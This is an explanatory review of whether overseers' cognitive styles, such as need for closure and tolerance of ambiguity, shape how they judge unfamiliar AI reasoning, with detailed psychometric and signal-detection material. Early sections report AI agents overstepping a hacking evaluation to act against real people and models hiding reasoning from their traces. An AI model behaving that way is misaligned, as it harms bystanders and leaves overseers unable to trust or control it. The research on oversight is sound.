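# Do overseers' cognitive styles affect how they judge unfamiliar AI reasoning?

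## What AI overseers judge, and how to tell whether they judge well

Human oversight of AI means people watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a specific task, and divides it into monitoring and intervening. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. An overseer is anyone whose judgement of a system's behaviour helps to train, approve, correct or stop it.

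Overseers increasingly have to judge reasoning that no person would have produced. Psychologists have long tried to measure how people differ in coping with unclear or unresolved material. Need for closure is the desire for a definite answer and an aversion to uncertainty. Tolerance of ambiguity is how comfortable a person is with unclear, complex or contradictory information. If traits like these affect which AI outputs people accept, organisations might want to select or train overseers with them in mind. No study so far appears to have measured either trait in people overseeing unfamiliar AI reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, so how far it applies to overseers depends largely on what people judged in each study and how their judgments were scored.

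### Raters, auditors and monitors

A rater scores or compares a model's outputs, often to produce training data. The main technique that uses such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert) explains that developers rely on human comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence. Raters first see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a separate "reward model" to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

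The preferred answer can still be wrong, because raters only judge it better than the alternative they were shown. Lambert also notes that the method relies on the common intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. That is plausible for a poem or a summary, but much less safe to assume when the answer depends on a chain of steps the rater could not have taken. If raters tend to favour long answers or strong openings, the reward model can learn that preference and pass it on to the finished model. A trait that pushed many raters in the same direction could spread in the same way.

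An auditor tests a model before or after release for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, does this for the most advanced models. The testing itself carries risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AI agents in a hacking evaluation went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and added real-time monitoring before resuming them. Auditors usually judge the model as a whole and have to draw on many runs, some of which are odd more because of the test than the model.

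A monitor watches a system in use, often by reading its reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer (also called its chain of thought). People no longer do most of the first reading. Developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and reasoning text, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and a detection can then trigger automated safeguards or human review (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026). So the human monitor probably sees mostly puzzling cases, with the routine ones already filtered out. These cases may also become harder to read. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from pre-release testing that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

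### Three cases of unfamiliar reasoning

Unfamiliar reasoning is model reasoning or behaviour whose steps a competent person would not have taken and cannot easily follow, whether or not it is correct. It comes in at least three forms, which call for different responses from the overseer.

Some unfamiliar AI reasoning is valid even though it looks bizarre to a human expert. Overseers should accept this reasoning, and those who treat strangeness as a fault will reject good work.

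Some AI reasoning is wrong but fluent. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by its models. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, reports that three of them contained a sign error and have since been withdrawn. A wrong sign does not make a page look suspicious, so a reader who cannot follow every step and judges by how competent the writing seems will miss it.

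In the remaining case, the text is strange, or deceptively ordinary, because it does not reflect the process that produced the answer. Models can now do a lot of work without writing it down. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI's testers found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any steps, competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. When a trace omits or misstates the real process, even a perfect reading of it cannot show whether the model behaved well, so the overseer needs other evidence.

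Strangeness alone doesn't show whether an action is bad or just unusual, so a person looking at a strange trace often cannot tell which it is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that monitoring requires a signal that distinguishes the two.

### The Riemann proof, where a machine checked the steps

In one famous case, people did not have to judge the unfamiliar reasoning themselves. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and wrote it up as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics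 and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer generally does the checking.

Verification took about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what it involved:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
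- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof.

Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a separate check at the University of Waterloo covered all 175,187 files and found no errors. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians normally need months to check a proof of this importance.

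The only thing left for people to judge was whether the formal statement meant what everyone took it to mean. Xena gives the example of a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is trivially false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. Of the roughly 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, though, the statement was short and experts had already reviewed it, so the remaining task was one people could do.

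Nobody had to understand the AI's argument for the Riemann Hypothesis, and at first hardly anyone did. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, called it almost unreadable. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, but the 22 November draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, refuse to call the argument a proof because they think a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, writing before the Riemann result in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), accepts claims verified in Lean but calls this basically an appeal to authority. These objections concern understanding and give no reason to doubt the theorem, so an overseer who judged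 correctness by intelligibility would have rejected a true result.

Most oversight has no equivalent of Lean, because a formal check needs an exact statement to check against, and none exists for "this advice was sound" or "this agent did what its operator wanted". Lambert's examples of domains where automatic checks work are mathematics problems with a correct answer and instructions precise enough for a program to test, such as writing a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Even in OpenAI's batch of mathematics papers, fewer than half came with any Lean code. For everything else, a person or another model has to read the material and judge it, and the overseer's own way of thinking could affect that judgment.

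### Scoring an overseer

The simplest measure of how well overseers judge is accuracy, the share of their judgements that are right. Measuring it requires cases where the researcher already knows the answer, usually because they planted the errors.

Consistency is whether a person gives the same verdict when they judge the same item again. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters facing noval cases often form a judgement on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so their verdict may change the next time. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, since a rater can make the same mistake every time. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. When a well-calibrated overseer is 80% confident in their verdicts, about 80% of those verdicts are right. Calibration matters because an overseer who knows when they are unsure can pass the case to someone else.

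Accuracy alone doesn't show whether overseers miss flaws or raise false alarms, a distinction that is central to the question about traits. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a problem in signal detection theory, a standard framework in the psychology of perception, and Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring in the same terms. If the "signal" is a flaw, flagging a flawed trace is a hit. Passing a flawed trace is a miss, which corresponds to overreliance, or accepting AI output that is wrong. Flagging a sound trace is a false alarm, which corresponds to underreliance, or rejecting AI output that is right.

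Two quantities then describe the overseer. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the person tells flawed traces from sound ones. The criterion, written c, is how readily they flag anything at all. The usual formulas, given for instance in *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

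Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. The value of c is positive when the person is reluctant to flag and negative when they are quick to flag.

Take an invented example. Two auditors each read 100 flawed and 100 sound traces.

| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces flagged, of 100 | 60 | 85 |
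| Sound traces flagged, of 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 77.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.51 | −0.26 |

For auditor A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 1.53 and a c of +0.51. For auditor B, the two z values are 1.04 and −0.52, which gives a d′ of 1.56 and a c of −0.26. With samples of this size, the standard error on each d′ is about 0.2, so the auditors are indistinguishable in sensitivity, meaning how well they tell good traces from bad ones. The standard error on each c is only about 0.1, so the gap of 0.77 between them indicates that B flags traces on much weaker evidence than A does.

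Which auditor is better depends on the setting. Suppose only one trace in ten is flawed, and each auditor reads a thousand. Auditor A flags 150 traces, of which 60 are flawed, and judges 87% of all traces correctly. Auditor B flags 355, of which 85 are flawed, and judges 71.5% correctly. A now looks far better on accuracy, though neither auditor's way of judging has changed. But A misses 40 flawed traces and B misses only 15, so B is the better choice if a single miss could be catastrophic.

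The two quantities can change separately in real data, though the clearest recent example involves machines. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models audited recommendations that were either correct or contained one planted error. The recommendation and evidence stayed fixed while the accompanying trace varied. The models caught nearly every error whatever the trace, but their criterion shifted, and each step up in the trace's detail raised the odds of wrongly rejecting correct work by about 44%. The false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model and barely changed in two others. A single accuracy figure can hide this difference between catching errors and raising false alarms. The results don't automatically carry over to people, and the models were always shown the evidence of error, which human overseers often don't have.

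A personality trait might affect either sensitivity or the criterion. Someone who dislikes uncertainty might stop reading early and miss the flaw, which would lower sensitivity. Or they might read just as carefully but reject whatever remains unresolved, which would shift the criterion. Raising sensitivity requires better knowledge, tools or information, or a different person. The criterion is easier to change. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that observers can adjust it according to the payoffs for hits and false alarms. If a trait only shifted the criterion, telling overseers how serious each kind of error is might deal with much of the problem, and there would be little need to screen anyone.

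### What counts as a cognitive style

A cognitive style is a stable preference in how a person takes in and weighs information. Examples include need for closure, tolerance of ambiguity, need for cognition (how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking), and actively open-minded thinking (the tendency to look for evidence against one's own view and revise that view accordingly). Researchers mostly measure these styles with questionnaires.

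Cognitive style is easy to confuse with other things that affect the same judgements. A monitor might flag a strange but correct trace because they lack the reasoning ability to follow it, don't know the subject, distrust AI in general, or are tired at the end of a long shift. They might also flag it because they find it hard to leave a question open, and rejecting the trace closes it. Only this last reason is a matter of cognitive style, but the record would show the same false alarm for all five.

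Gaube and colleagues list several influences on judgement besides cognitive style. Attention, motivation and training affect whether overseers notice a cue, while experience, prior beliefs and how serious they think errors would be affect how they interpret it. People are also poor at staying vigilant through long periods of passive watching. Such states can be studied with the same tools. *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* uses both d′ and the criterion because the two can affect accuracy independently. Different influences call for different remedies, such as breaks for tired overseers and instruction for inexperienced ones. Before attributing a difference in judgement to style, researchers would need to measure ability, subject knowledge and attitude to AI in the same people, and preferably test them more than once, since a style, unlike fatigue,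 should persist from one week to the next.

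## How cognitive styles are measured, and how far the scales can be trusted

In a typical cognitive-style questionnaire, respondents rate how much they agree with each statement, and researchers average the ratings into a score. Researchers assess the score's precision by its internal consistency and retest reliability. Internal consistency, usually reported as Cronbach's alpha, is high when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the rest, and it rises with the number of statements. Retest reliability is the correlation between the scores the same people get on two occasions. Researchers often treat .70 as the minimum for either. A precise score can still measure the wrong thing, which is harder to rule out.

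Psychologists have tested these scales mostly on students and online volunteers. The sample most similar to overseers is a group of financial auditors. In *Characteristics of Creativity in Relation to Auditors' Recognition of Fraud Cues*, Herron (2012) gave them the need for closure scale and had them look for signs of fraud in a written case, but used the scale as one of four measures of creativity.

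### Need for closure

Donna Webster and Arie Kruglanski published the standard questionnaire for need for closure, a concept Kruglanski introduced, in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (1994). Its 42 items cover five facets: preference for order, preference for predictability, decisiveness, discomfort with ambiguity, and closed-mindedness. To validate it, they compared groups they expected to differ and checked the scores against related personality measures. They also reproduced effects that earlier experiments had obtained by temporarily raising need for closure, which noise or time pressure can do.

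In 1997 Neuberg, Judice and West argued that the scale measures more than one thing. In their data, items from four of the facets grouped together, while the decisiveness items formed a separate, unrelated factor. This makes a total score hard to interpret, since one person can get it by deciding quickly and another by liking a tidy life. Kruglanski and colleagues dismissed the critique as "psychometric nay-saying" in a paper the same year, and the argument continued for years.

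Arne Roets and Alain Van Hiel identified a likely cause in *Separating ability from need* (2007). The trait is a felt need to decide quickly, but the old decisiveness items mostly measured the ability to do so. On the 1994 scale, a fast and accurate auditor who didn't mind uncertainty could therefore have gained points for need for closure. Roets and Van Hiel replaced the seven old items with six about wanting quick, unambiguous answers. Unlike the old items, the new ones predicted how readily people seized on an answer even after accounting for their ability to reach one. Kruglanski and colleagues later accepted the revision as an improvement.

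The revised scale has 41 items, and researchers who found that too long often made their own selections of 8, 14 or 26 items, generally without reporting which ones. Roets and Van Hiel offered a standard short form in *Item selection and validation of a brief, 15-item version*. They pooled answers from 1,584 people and kept the three items from each facet that correlated most strongly with the overall score. Alpha is .87 for the short form and .90 for the full one. Retest reliability over a month, measured in 93 people, was .79 for the short form and .87 for the full one. The two versions correlate at .95, but this probably overstates their agreement, because participants filled in only the full version and the researchers took the 15 answers from it.

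The table gives one item from each facet of the short form. The loading is the item's correlation with the common dimension behind the whole scale.

| Facet | Example item | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Order | "I enjoy having a clear and structured mode of life" | .76 |
| Predictability | "I dislike unpredictable situations" | .76 |
| Discomfort with ambiguity | "I don't like situations that are uncertain" | .67 |
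| Decisiveness (revised) | "When I have made a decision, I feel relieved" | .48 |
| Closed-mindedness | "I do not usually consult many different opinions before forming my own view" | .24 |

Closed-mindedness fits the scale poorly. In the 41-item version, four of its eight items have loadings between −.06 and .09, including the ones about considering many opinions on a problem and seeing how both sides of a conflict could be right. These four items are reverse-scored, but that doesn't explain their low loadings, since reverse-scored predictability items load at .44 to .54. The total score is therefore a much better measure of liking routine than of refusing to consider other views, though the refusal seems more likely to affect how someone reads a strange trace. Researchers interested in closed-mindedness would need to analyse it separately. Roets and Van Hiel advise using the full scale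 for that, because they chose the short form's items to represent the overall trait rather than its individual facets.

*Rethinking the need and ability to achieve cognitive structure* pooled the scale's items with those of four similar questionnaires and also found only partial support for the five facets. In 2005 Pierro and Kruglanski produced a 14-item version that replaces the facets with two tendencies, urgency (wanting to close a question) and permanence (wanting it to stay closed). *Psychometric Properties of the Need for Cognitive Closure Scale* (2025), a Peruvian study, cites a correlation of .93 between this version and the original, and a retest reliability of .84. Any two studies of "need for closure" may therefore have used quite different questions.

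### Tolerance of ambiguity

The psychologist Else Frenkel-Brunswik introduced tolerance of ambiguity in the late 1940s, in research on prejudice and authoritarianism. She described intolerant people as resorting to black-and-white solutions and settling questions too early, often neglecting reality. *Ambiguity tolerance in organizations* (McLain, Kefallonitis and Armani, 2015) reports that an opposing school regarded people who could not reach a clear interpretation as psychologically weak. It adds that the evidence linking intolerance of ambiguity to prejudice was inconclusive, and that later researchers narrowed the concept to how people react to ambiguous material.

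Frenkel-Brunswik tested tolerance of ambiguity by showing participants a drawing of a dog, then a series in which the dog gradually turned into a cat. She counted those who went on saying "dog" the longest as the least tolerant. MacDonald (1970), in *Revised Scale for Ambiguity Tolerance*, argued that this measures rigidity. A rigid person keeps an answer despite the evidence against it, whereas someone who is only intolerant of ambiguity may readily replace it with a better one. On that view, an intolerant person might say "cat" early to escape the unclear pictures. Predictions about overseers would be uncertain for the same reason, since discomfort with ambiguity could make them stick to a first impression or drop it quickly.

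Stanley Budner's 1962 questionnaire became the standard measure of intolerance of ambiguity, which he defined as a tendency to see ambiguous situations as threats. Its 16 items concern situations that are new, complex or insoluble. UBC Sauder's *Intolerance of Ambiguity Scale* reproduces items such as the claim that an expert without a definite answer "probably doesn't know too much" and, scored in reverse, the claim that complicated problems are more fun than simple ones.

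The reliability of Budner's scale is poor. MacDonald reports that alpha ranged from .39 to .62 in 13 of Budner's samples, with a mean of about .49, which implies that roughly half the variation in scores is noise. The scale also has no established cut-off. Budner split respondents at the median, so the same person could count as tolerant in one group and intolerant in another. *Impostor phenomenon and ambiguity tolerance in practicing physical therapists* notes these faults but still calls it the most widely used scale of its kind. Its rivals in the 1960s were worse, and two had internal consistencies of .08 and .16.

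MacDonald built his scale, the AT-20, by adding four items to an earlier set of 16 true-or-false statements. Internal consistency was .73 in the 74 students he used to develop it, but fell to .63 when he gave it to 789 others. He also reports a retest correlation of .63 over six months, but he tested only 24 men, so the true figure could be anywhere from about .30 to .82. As evidence that the scale measures tolerance of ambiguity, he reports that higher scorers unscrambled more anagrams in three minutes (r = .33, 50 high-school students). But anagrams have definite solutions, so they may not test tolerance of ambiguity, and verbal ability could explain the result just as well.

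One AT-20 item, about being bothered when "unable to follow another person's train of thought", is unusually close to the overseer's situation. *Quantitative metrics and psychometric scales in the visual art and medical education* describes a seven-item version of Budner's scale for doctors that includes a nearly identical statement. Agreement with this statement is hard to interpret. One rater who is bothered by not following a trace might reject it, while another might reread it until it makes sense. Both would score as intolerant, but they would probably judge very differently.

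The medical version is also imprecise. *Translating and Validating the Japanese Version of the Tolerance for Ambiguity Scale* reported an alpha of .72 for the whole scale and .60 and .62 for its two parts. *Tolerance for uncertainty and medical students' specialty choices* found an alpha of .58 for a modified tolerance for ambiguity scale. The scale correlated only .24 and .21 with two other measures of how people handle uncertainty, which is very low for instruments meant to measure much the same thing.

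David McLain's Multiple Stimulus Types Ambiguity Tolerance Scale is more reliable. The current version, the MSTAT-II, has 13 statements about reactions to new, complex, insoluble or generally ambiguous situations, and higher scores indicate attraction to them rather than aversion. Alpha was .82 in *Temperament and character profiles of medical students associated with tolerance of ambiguity*, and between .78 and .83 on three occasions in *Nurturing creativity in comfort*, which used a Spanish translation.

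A single score may still hide differences that matter. The Multidimensional Attitude Toward Ambiguity Scale divides the trait into three parts with seven items each, which *Ambiguity tolerance and resting-state functional connectivity* describes as follows:

- discomfort with ambiguity, meaning negative emotional reactions to it
- absolutism, meaning rigid, all-or-nothing thinking
- need for complexity and novelty, meaning a desire for new and complicated information

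Users normally report the three scores separately rather than as a total. This is useful for research on overseers because someone can dislike ambiguity and still seek out complicated material. Such a person might read a strange trace more closely than a colleague who is comfortable with it but not very interested.

Tolerance of ambiguity may also be less stable than the word "trait" implies. Endres, Camp and Milner (2015), in *Is ambiguity tolerance malleable?*, varied how ambiguous the situation was for 306 students during an assessment of their management skills. Students in the low- and moderate-ambiguity conditions later reported more tolerance than both those in the high-ambiguity condition and a separate group of 103 students who had not taken part. If clear information can raise the score, a rater's score may partly reflect how good their employer's guidelines are. Measuring the trait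 before raters start the work would reduce this problem.

### Ambiguity attitude and intolerance of uncertainty

Economists also study reactions to ambiguity, but by ambiguity they mean only unknown probabilities. In *Decision-making in Multiple Sclerosis*, researchers offered Spanish neurologists a choice between two gambles that each paid €400 or nothing. One had a known 50% chance of winning, and the other had an unknown chance. People who prefer the known odds, even when these are somewhat unfavourable, are ambiguity-averse.

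This preference may have little to do with the psychologist's trait. *Are ambiguity aversion and ambiguity intolerance identical?* points out that choices between gambles depend on how likely people think they are to win, so optimism can affect them, whereas intolerance is discomfort with anything that isn't clear-cut. The psychologist's trait is more relevant to overseers, because they usually have no stated odds to compare when they read a strange trace.

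Gamble-based preferences are also too unstable to serve as a measure of cognitive style. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a study in which only 57% of participants showed the same ambiguity preference after two months, compared with 85% for preferences about known risks. In another study it cites, retest correlations for ambiguity preferences were .29 to .32.

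A third concept, intolerance of uncertainty, is distress at not knowing what will happen, whether or not the material is confusing or contradictory. It is used mostly in research on worry and anxiety. In *Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes*, people who scored higher on intolerance of uncertainty chose the ambiguous lottery slightly more often (r about .30), the opposite of what one would expect if the scale and the lottery choices measured the same aversion. Their scores were not reliably related to the ambiguity attitudes the researchers estimated by modeling those choices, but with about 50 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest relation.

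Scales don't always measure what their names suggest. *Greater tolerance of uncertainty facilitates thriving in doctors entering postgraduate training* treats ambiguity as a property of the material and uncertainty as a person's awareness of lacking information. By that distinction, the 29-item Tolerance of Ambiguity in Medical Students and Doctors scale measures tolerance of uncertainty. Anyone comparing studies of "ambiguity" therefore has to look at each scale's items.

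### Need for cognition, open-mindedness and cognitive reflection

Need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking have more reliable questionnaires. The usual need for cognition scale has 18 items, such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". A recent scale for actively open-minded thinking has 13, including one on whether people should consider evidence against their opinions. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, gave both to 376 American adults and found alphas of .94 and .85. The open-mindedness items mostly concern what people *should* do, so respondents can sincerely agree with them without thinking that way themselves.

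The cognitive reflection test instead requires respondents to solve problems. Each problem has a tempting wrong answer, and the test is meant to show whether people stop and check it. In one, a farmer has 15 sheep, all but 8 die, and respondents say how many are left. The tempting answer is 7, but 84% of Lau and colleagues' sample correctly answered 8. Only 35% realised that a hole three feet deep, wide and long contains no dirt.

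The score partly measures ability, although researchers often treat it as a measure of thinking style. Lau and colleagues cite work showing that scores depend heavily on general intelligence, numeracy and working memory. They also cite studies in which 40–50% or more of online and student participants had seen the items before, and this prior exposure raises scores. If high scorers turn out to be better at catching flawed AI reasoning, the reason may be greater ability or more experience with tests rather than thinking style.

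### How much the traits overlap

The scales overlap enough that researchers who use only one may attribute an effect to the wrong trait. The need-for-closure figures in the table are for the 41-item version of that scale.

| Measures | Correlation | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Need for closure and need for structure | .80 | Roets and Van Hiel |
| Need for closure and right-wing authoritarianism | .57 | Roets and Van Hiel |
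| Need for closure and openness to experience | −.50 | Roets and Van Hiel |
| Need for closure and conscientiousness | .33 | Roets and Van Hiel |
| Need for closure and need for cognition | −.29 | Roets and Van Hiel |
| Tolerance of ambiguity (AT-20) and dogmatism | −.42 | MacDonald |
| Tolerance of ambiguity (AT-20) and rigidity | −.41 | MacDonald |

Need for closure and need for structure are nearly the same trait. The link with need for cognition is much weaker, so wanting an answer and disliking effortful thought are largely separate. *Coping with failures* notes that need for closure also correlates with intolerance of ambiguity. Some of that overlap is built in, because discomfort with ambiguity is one of the five facets of need for closure.

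Raters with a high need for closure are also likely to be more authoritarian and to score lower on openness to experience, one of the "Big Five" personality traits. If they reject correct but strange reasoning more often than other raters, either trait could be the cause. Intelligence could also explain the difference. Neither Roets and Van Hiel nor Lau and colleagues gave participants a full intelligence test, so their results cannot show how far these questionnaire scores are independent of intelligence. A study of overseers would therefore have to measure both openness and ability.

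### A scale made for AI use

General traits may be too broad, so Lau and colleagues developed the Critical Thinking in AI Use scale. Its 13 items cover verification (five items, such as "I try to check whether AI content is reliable"), motivation to understand how AI works (four), and reflection on AI's ethical and social effects (four). Alpha was .88 and .92 in two samples. Retest reliability was .70 after one week and .65 after two, which is rather low over so short a time for a disposition that is supposed to be stable.

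Scores on the new scale correlated .70 with an existing scale of critical thinking disposition, .36 with need for cognition and .20 with actively open-minded thinking. Correlations with openness were .21 and .24. The new scale thus seems to measure largely general critical thinking applied to AI. Scores did not predict performance on the cognitive reflection test, and the slight relation between them was negative.

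In the final study, 191 people judged twelve statements from a chatbot running on GPT-4o, half of which were true. The chatbot supplied a working link to relevant evidence for half the statements, and for the rest the link was missing, broken or irrelevant. Participants could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". People who scored one point higher on the five-point scale were on average 6.9 percentage points more accurate, and the scale explained 6% of the variation in accuracy between people. It explained 2% of the variation in how much checking people said they had done, and 3% of the variation in how many methods they had used.

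The checking results are weak evidence about behaviour, because participants reported their own checking. People who describe themselves as checkers on a questionnaire may well report checking ten minutes later, whether or not they did. Accuracy is more objective, but "unsure" counted as wrong, which gave an advantage to anyone willing to commit to an answer. When half the statements are true, a guess is right half the time. The scale predicted accuracy best where there was no usable evidence, explaining 8% of the differences, compared with only 1% where a relevant link was available. Lau and colleagues conclude that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere. High scorers may also have known more to begin with, which the study did not measure, or been readier to guess.

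Nobody has yet shown that the scale predicts checking better than general traits do. Lau and colleagues measured need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking in an earlier sample, but not in the people who did the fact-checking task. A proper comparison would require giving all three questionnaires to the same people, recording what they click on and look up, and testing whether the AI scale still predicts checking after controlling for the general traits. The task also used only single factual claims, so it can't show whether high scorers would be better at following a long reasoning trace.

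### How measurement error weakens results

An unreliable scale makes a real relationship look smaller than it is. The effect is called attenuation, and a simple formula describes it:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the trait score × reliability of the judgement score)

Suppose the true correlation between a trait and some aspect of overseers' judgement is .30. If the trait score has a reliability of .80 and the judgement score .50, researchers should expect to observe .30 × √(.80 × .50), or about .19. A weaker correlation takes more people to detect. For the conventional 80% chance of finding it at the 5% significance level, the number needed is approximately:

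n = (2.80 / artanh r)² + 3

The sample-size formula uses artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which is a standard transformation for correlations. It gives about 85 people for an r of .30 and about 215 for an r of .19.

The choice of questionnaire therefore greatly affects the cost of a study. In the next table, the true correlation stays at .30 and the reliability of the judgement score at .50, and the questionnaires' reliabilities are those reported above.

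| Trait measure | Reliability | Expected r | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-item need for closure scale | .87 | .20 | about 200 |
| MSTAT-II | .82 | .19 | about 210 |
| Budner's scale | .49 | .15 | about 355 |
| Choices between gambles | .30 | .12 | about 580 |

With 85 participants and Budner's scale, a study would detect this relationship only about a quarter of the time, so a null result would be weak evidence that the trait doesn't matter.

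A reliability of .50 is a reasonable assumption for the judgement score. In the earlier example of two auditors, sensitivity (d′) had a standard error of about 0.2 even after each auditor had read 200 traces. If overseers' true sensitivities also have a standard deviation of 0.2, half the variation in their scores is noise, which gives a reliability of .50. The criterion had a standard error of only about 0.1, so the same spread in true criterion values would give a reliability of .80. With a trait scale whose reliability is also .80, a study would need about 135 people to find an effect on the criterion and about 215 to find an equally strong effect on sensitivity. Because the criterion is measured more precisely, researchers could easily conclude, wrongly, that a trait affects only how readily people flag traces.

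The formula can also be rearranged to estimate what a correlation would be without measurement error. Dividing the correlation of .80 between need for closure and need for structure by the square root of the product of their reliabilities (.90 and .89) gives about .89, which strengthens the case that they are one trait.

### Faking, culture and behavioural tests

Many of the items have an obvious "good" answer. Few people applying to audit AI systems would disagree with "I think it is important to check the accuracy of AI information". The usual defence is that scores barely correlate with scales that detect people who present themselves too favourably. MacDonald found a correlation of .02 in 341 students, and Lau and colleagues found .01 in 290 adults. These results suggest that vanity doesn't distort the answers much in research. But the volunteers had nothing to gain from a particular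 score, so the results don't show how people would answer if a job depended on it.

Scale scores are harder to compare when raters in several countries do the same work. A difference in averages is meaningful only if the items relate to the trait in the same way in each group, which statisticians call measurement invariance. Lau and colleagues showed this for men and women, but relied mainly on English-speaking online and university samples. *The Need for Cognitive Closure Scale* (2002) tested the structure of the need for closure scale in Polish, Flemish, Korean and American samples. For attitudes to ambiguity, even the number of components is uncertain. In *Attitudes towards Ambiguity in Japanese Healthy Volunteers* (2017), Enoki, Koda and colleagues gave a scale written in Japanese to 1,019 people and found four components: enjoyment, anxiety, exclusion and noninterference. An older five-component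 model fitted about equally well. These findings don't rule out using the scales abroad, but a gap between Japanese and American raters, for example, could come from the questionnaire rather than the trait.

Behavioural tests avoid some of these problems, since people cannot pass the cognitive reflection test just by saying they are reflective. But they are not necessarily better measures of style. Scores on that test also depend on ability and practice, people's choices between gambles change from one month to the next, and Frenkel-Brunswik's pictures may have measured rigidity instead. *Predicting attitudes toward ambiguity using natural language processing on free descriptions* tried a method between questionnaires and behavioural tests. Participants wrote at least 100 characters on how they typically react to situations such as being unsure of their responsibilities at work, and software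 predicted their questionnaire scores from the text. Written answers let people explain themselves, but they are still self-descriptions, and the researchers still had to judge the predictions against the questionnaires.

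## What research on need for closure predicts

Of the traits described so far, need for closure has the most developed theory. Kruglanski built it as part of a general account of how people form beliefs, and the main paper on it is *Motivated Closing of the Mind* (1996), which he wrote with Donna Webster. The evidence comes from studies of mock juries, stock picking, legal exercises and financial auditing rather than AI oversight, and it supports more than one prediction about overseers.

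### Seizing and freezing

Kruglanski's theory treats everyday belief formation as a rough version of what scientists do. A person faces a question, thinks of a possible answer, checks it against the available information, and then accepts it or looks for another (Strojny, Kossowska and Strojny, 2016, *When the Need for Closure Promotes Complex Cognition*). Information counts as evidence only if it connects with something the person already believes. In the paper's example, someone who hears that Charles graduated from a seminary concludes that he is a priest only if they believe that all seminary graduates are priests.

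An overseer's judgement would work the same way. If a reasoning trace jumps to an answer without showing any work, an overseer who believes that models skip steps when they have something to hide will suspect deception, while one who believes that capable models often skip easy steps will see nothing wrong. Need for closure affects how soon a person stops looking for an answer and how firmly they hold on to the one they find, but it doesn't supply either of these beliefs.

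The theory divides the process into two phases. During "seizing", the person has no answer yet, finds this uncomfortable and grabs at early cues that might supply one. Once they regard a tentative guess as fact, "freezing" begins, and they protect that answer from new information. People with a high need for closure usually seize on cues faster and protect their answer more strongly. Kruglanski and Webster call the underlying tendencies urgency and permanence, and the 14-item questionnaire measures both.

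In a 1987 experiment that Strojny and colleagues describe, Ofra Mayseless and Kruglanski briefly flashed digits on a screen and let participants repeat the display until they felt sure. Participants who were led to want to avoid closure looked more often than those who were led to need it. This result fits the theory but doesn't separate the two phases, because extra looks could mean that someone was slower to form an answer or that they formed one quickly and were willing to check it.

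People high in need for closure also tend to be more confident in their judgements, even though they have usually considered less information. An overseer like this would be poorly calibrated and might not seek a second opinion on the cases that most need one.

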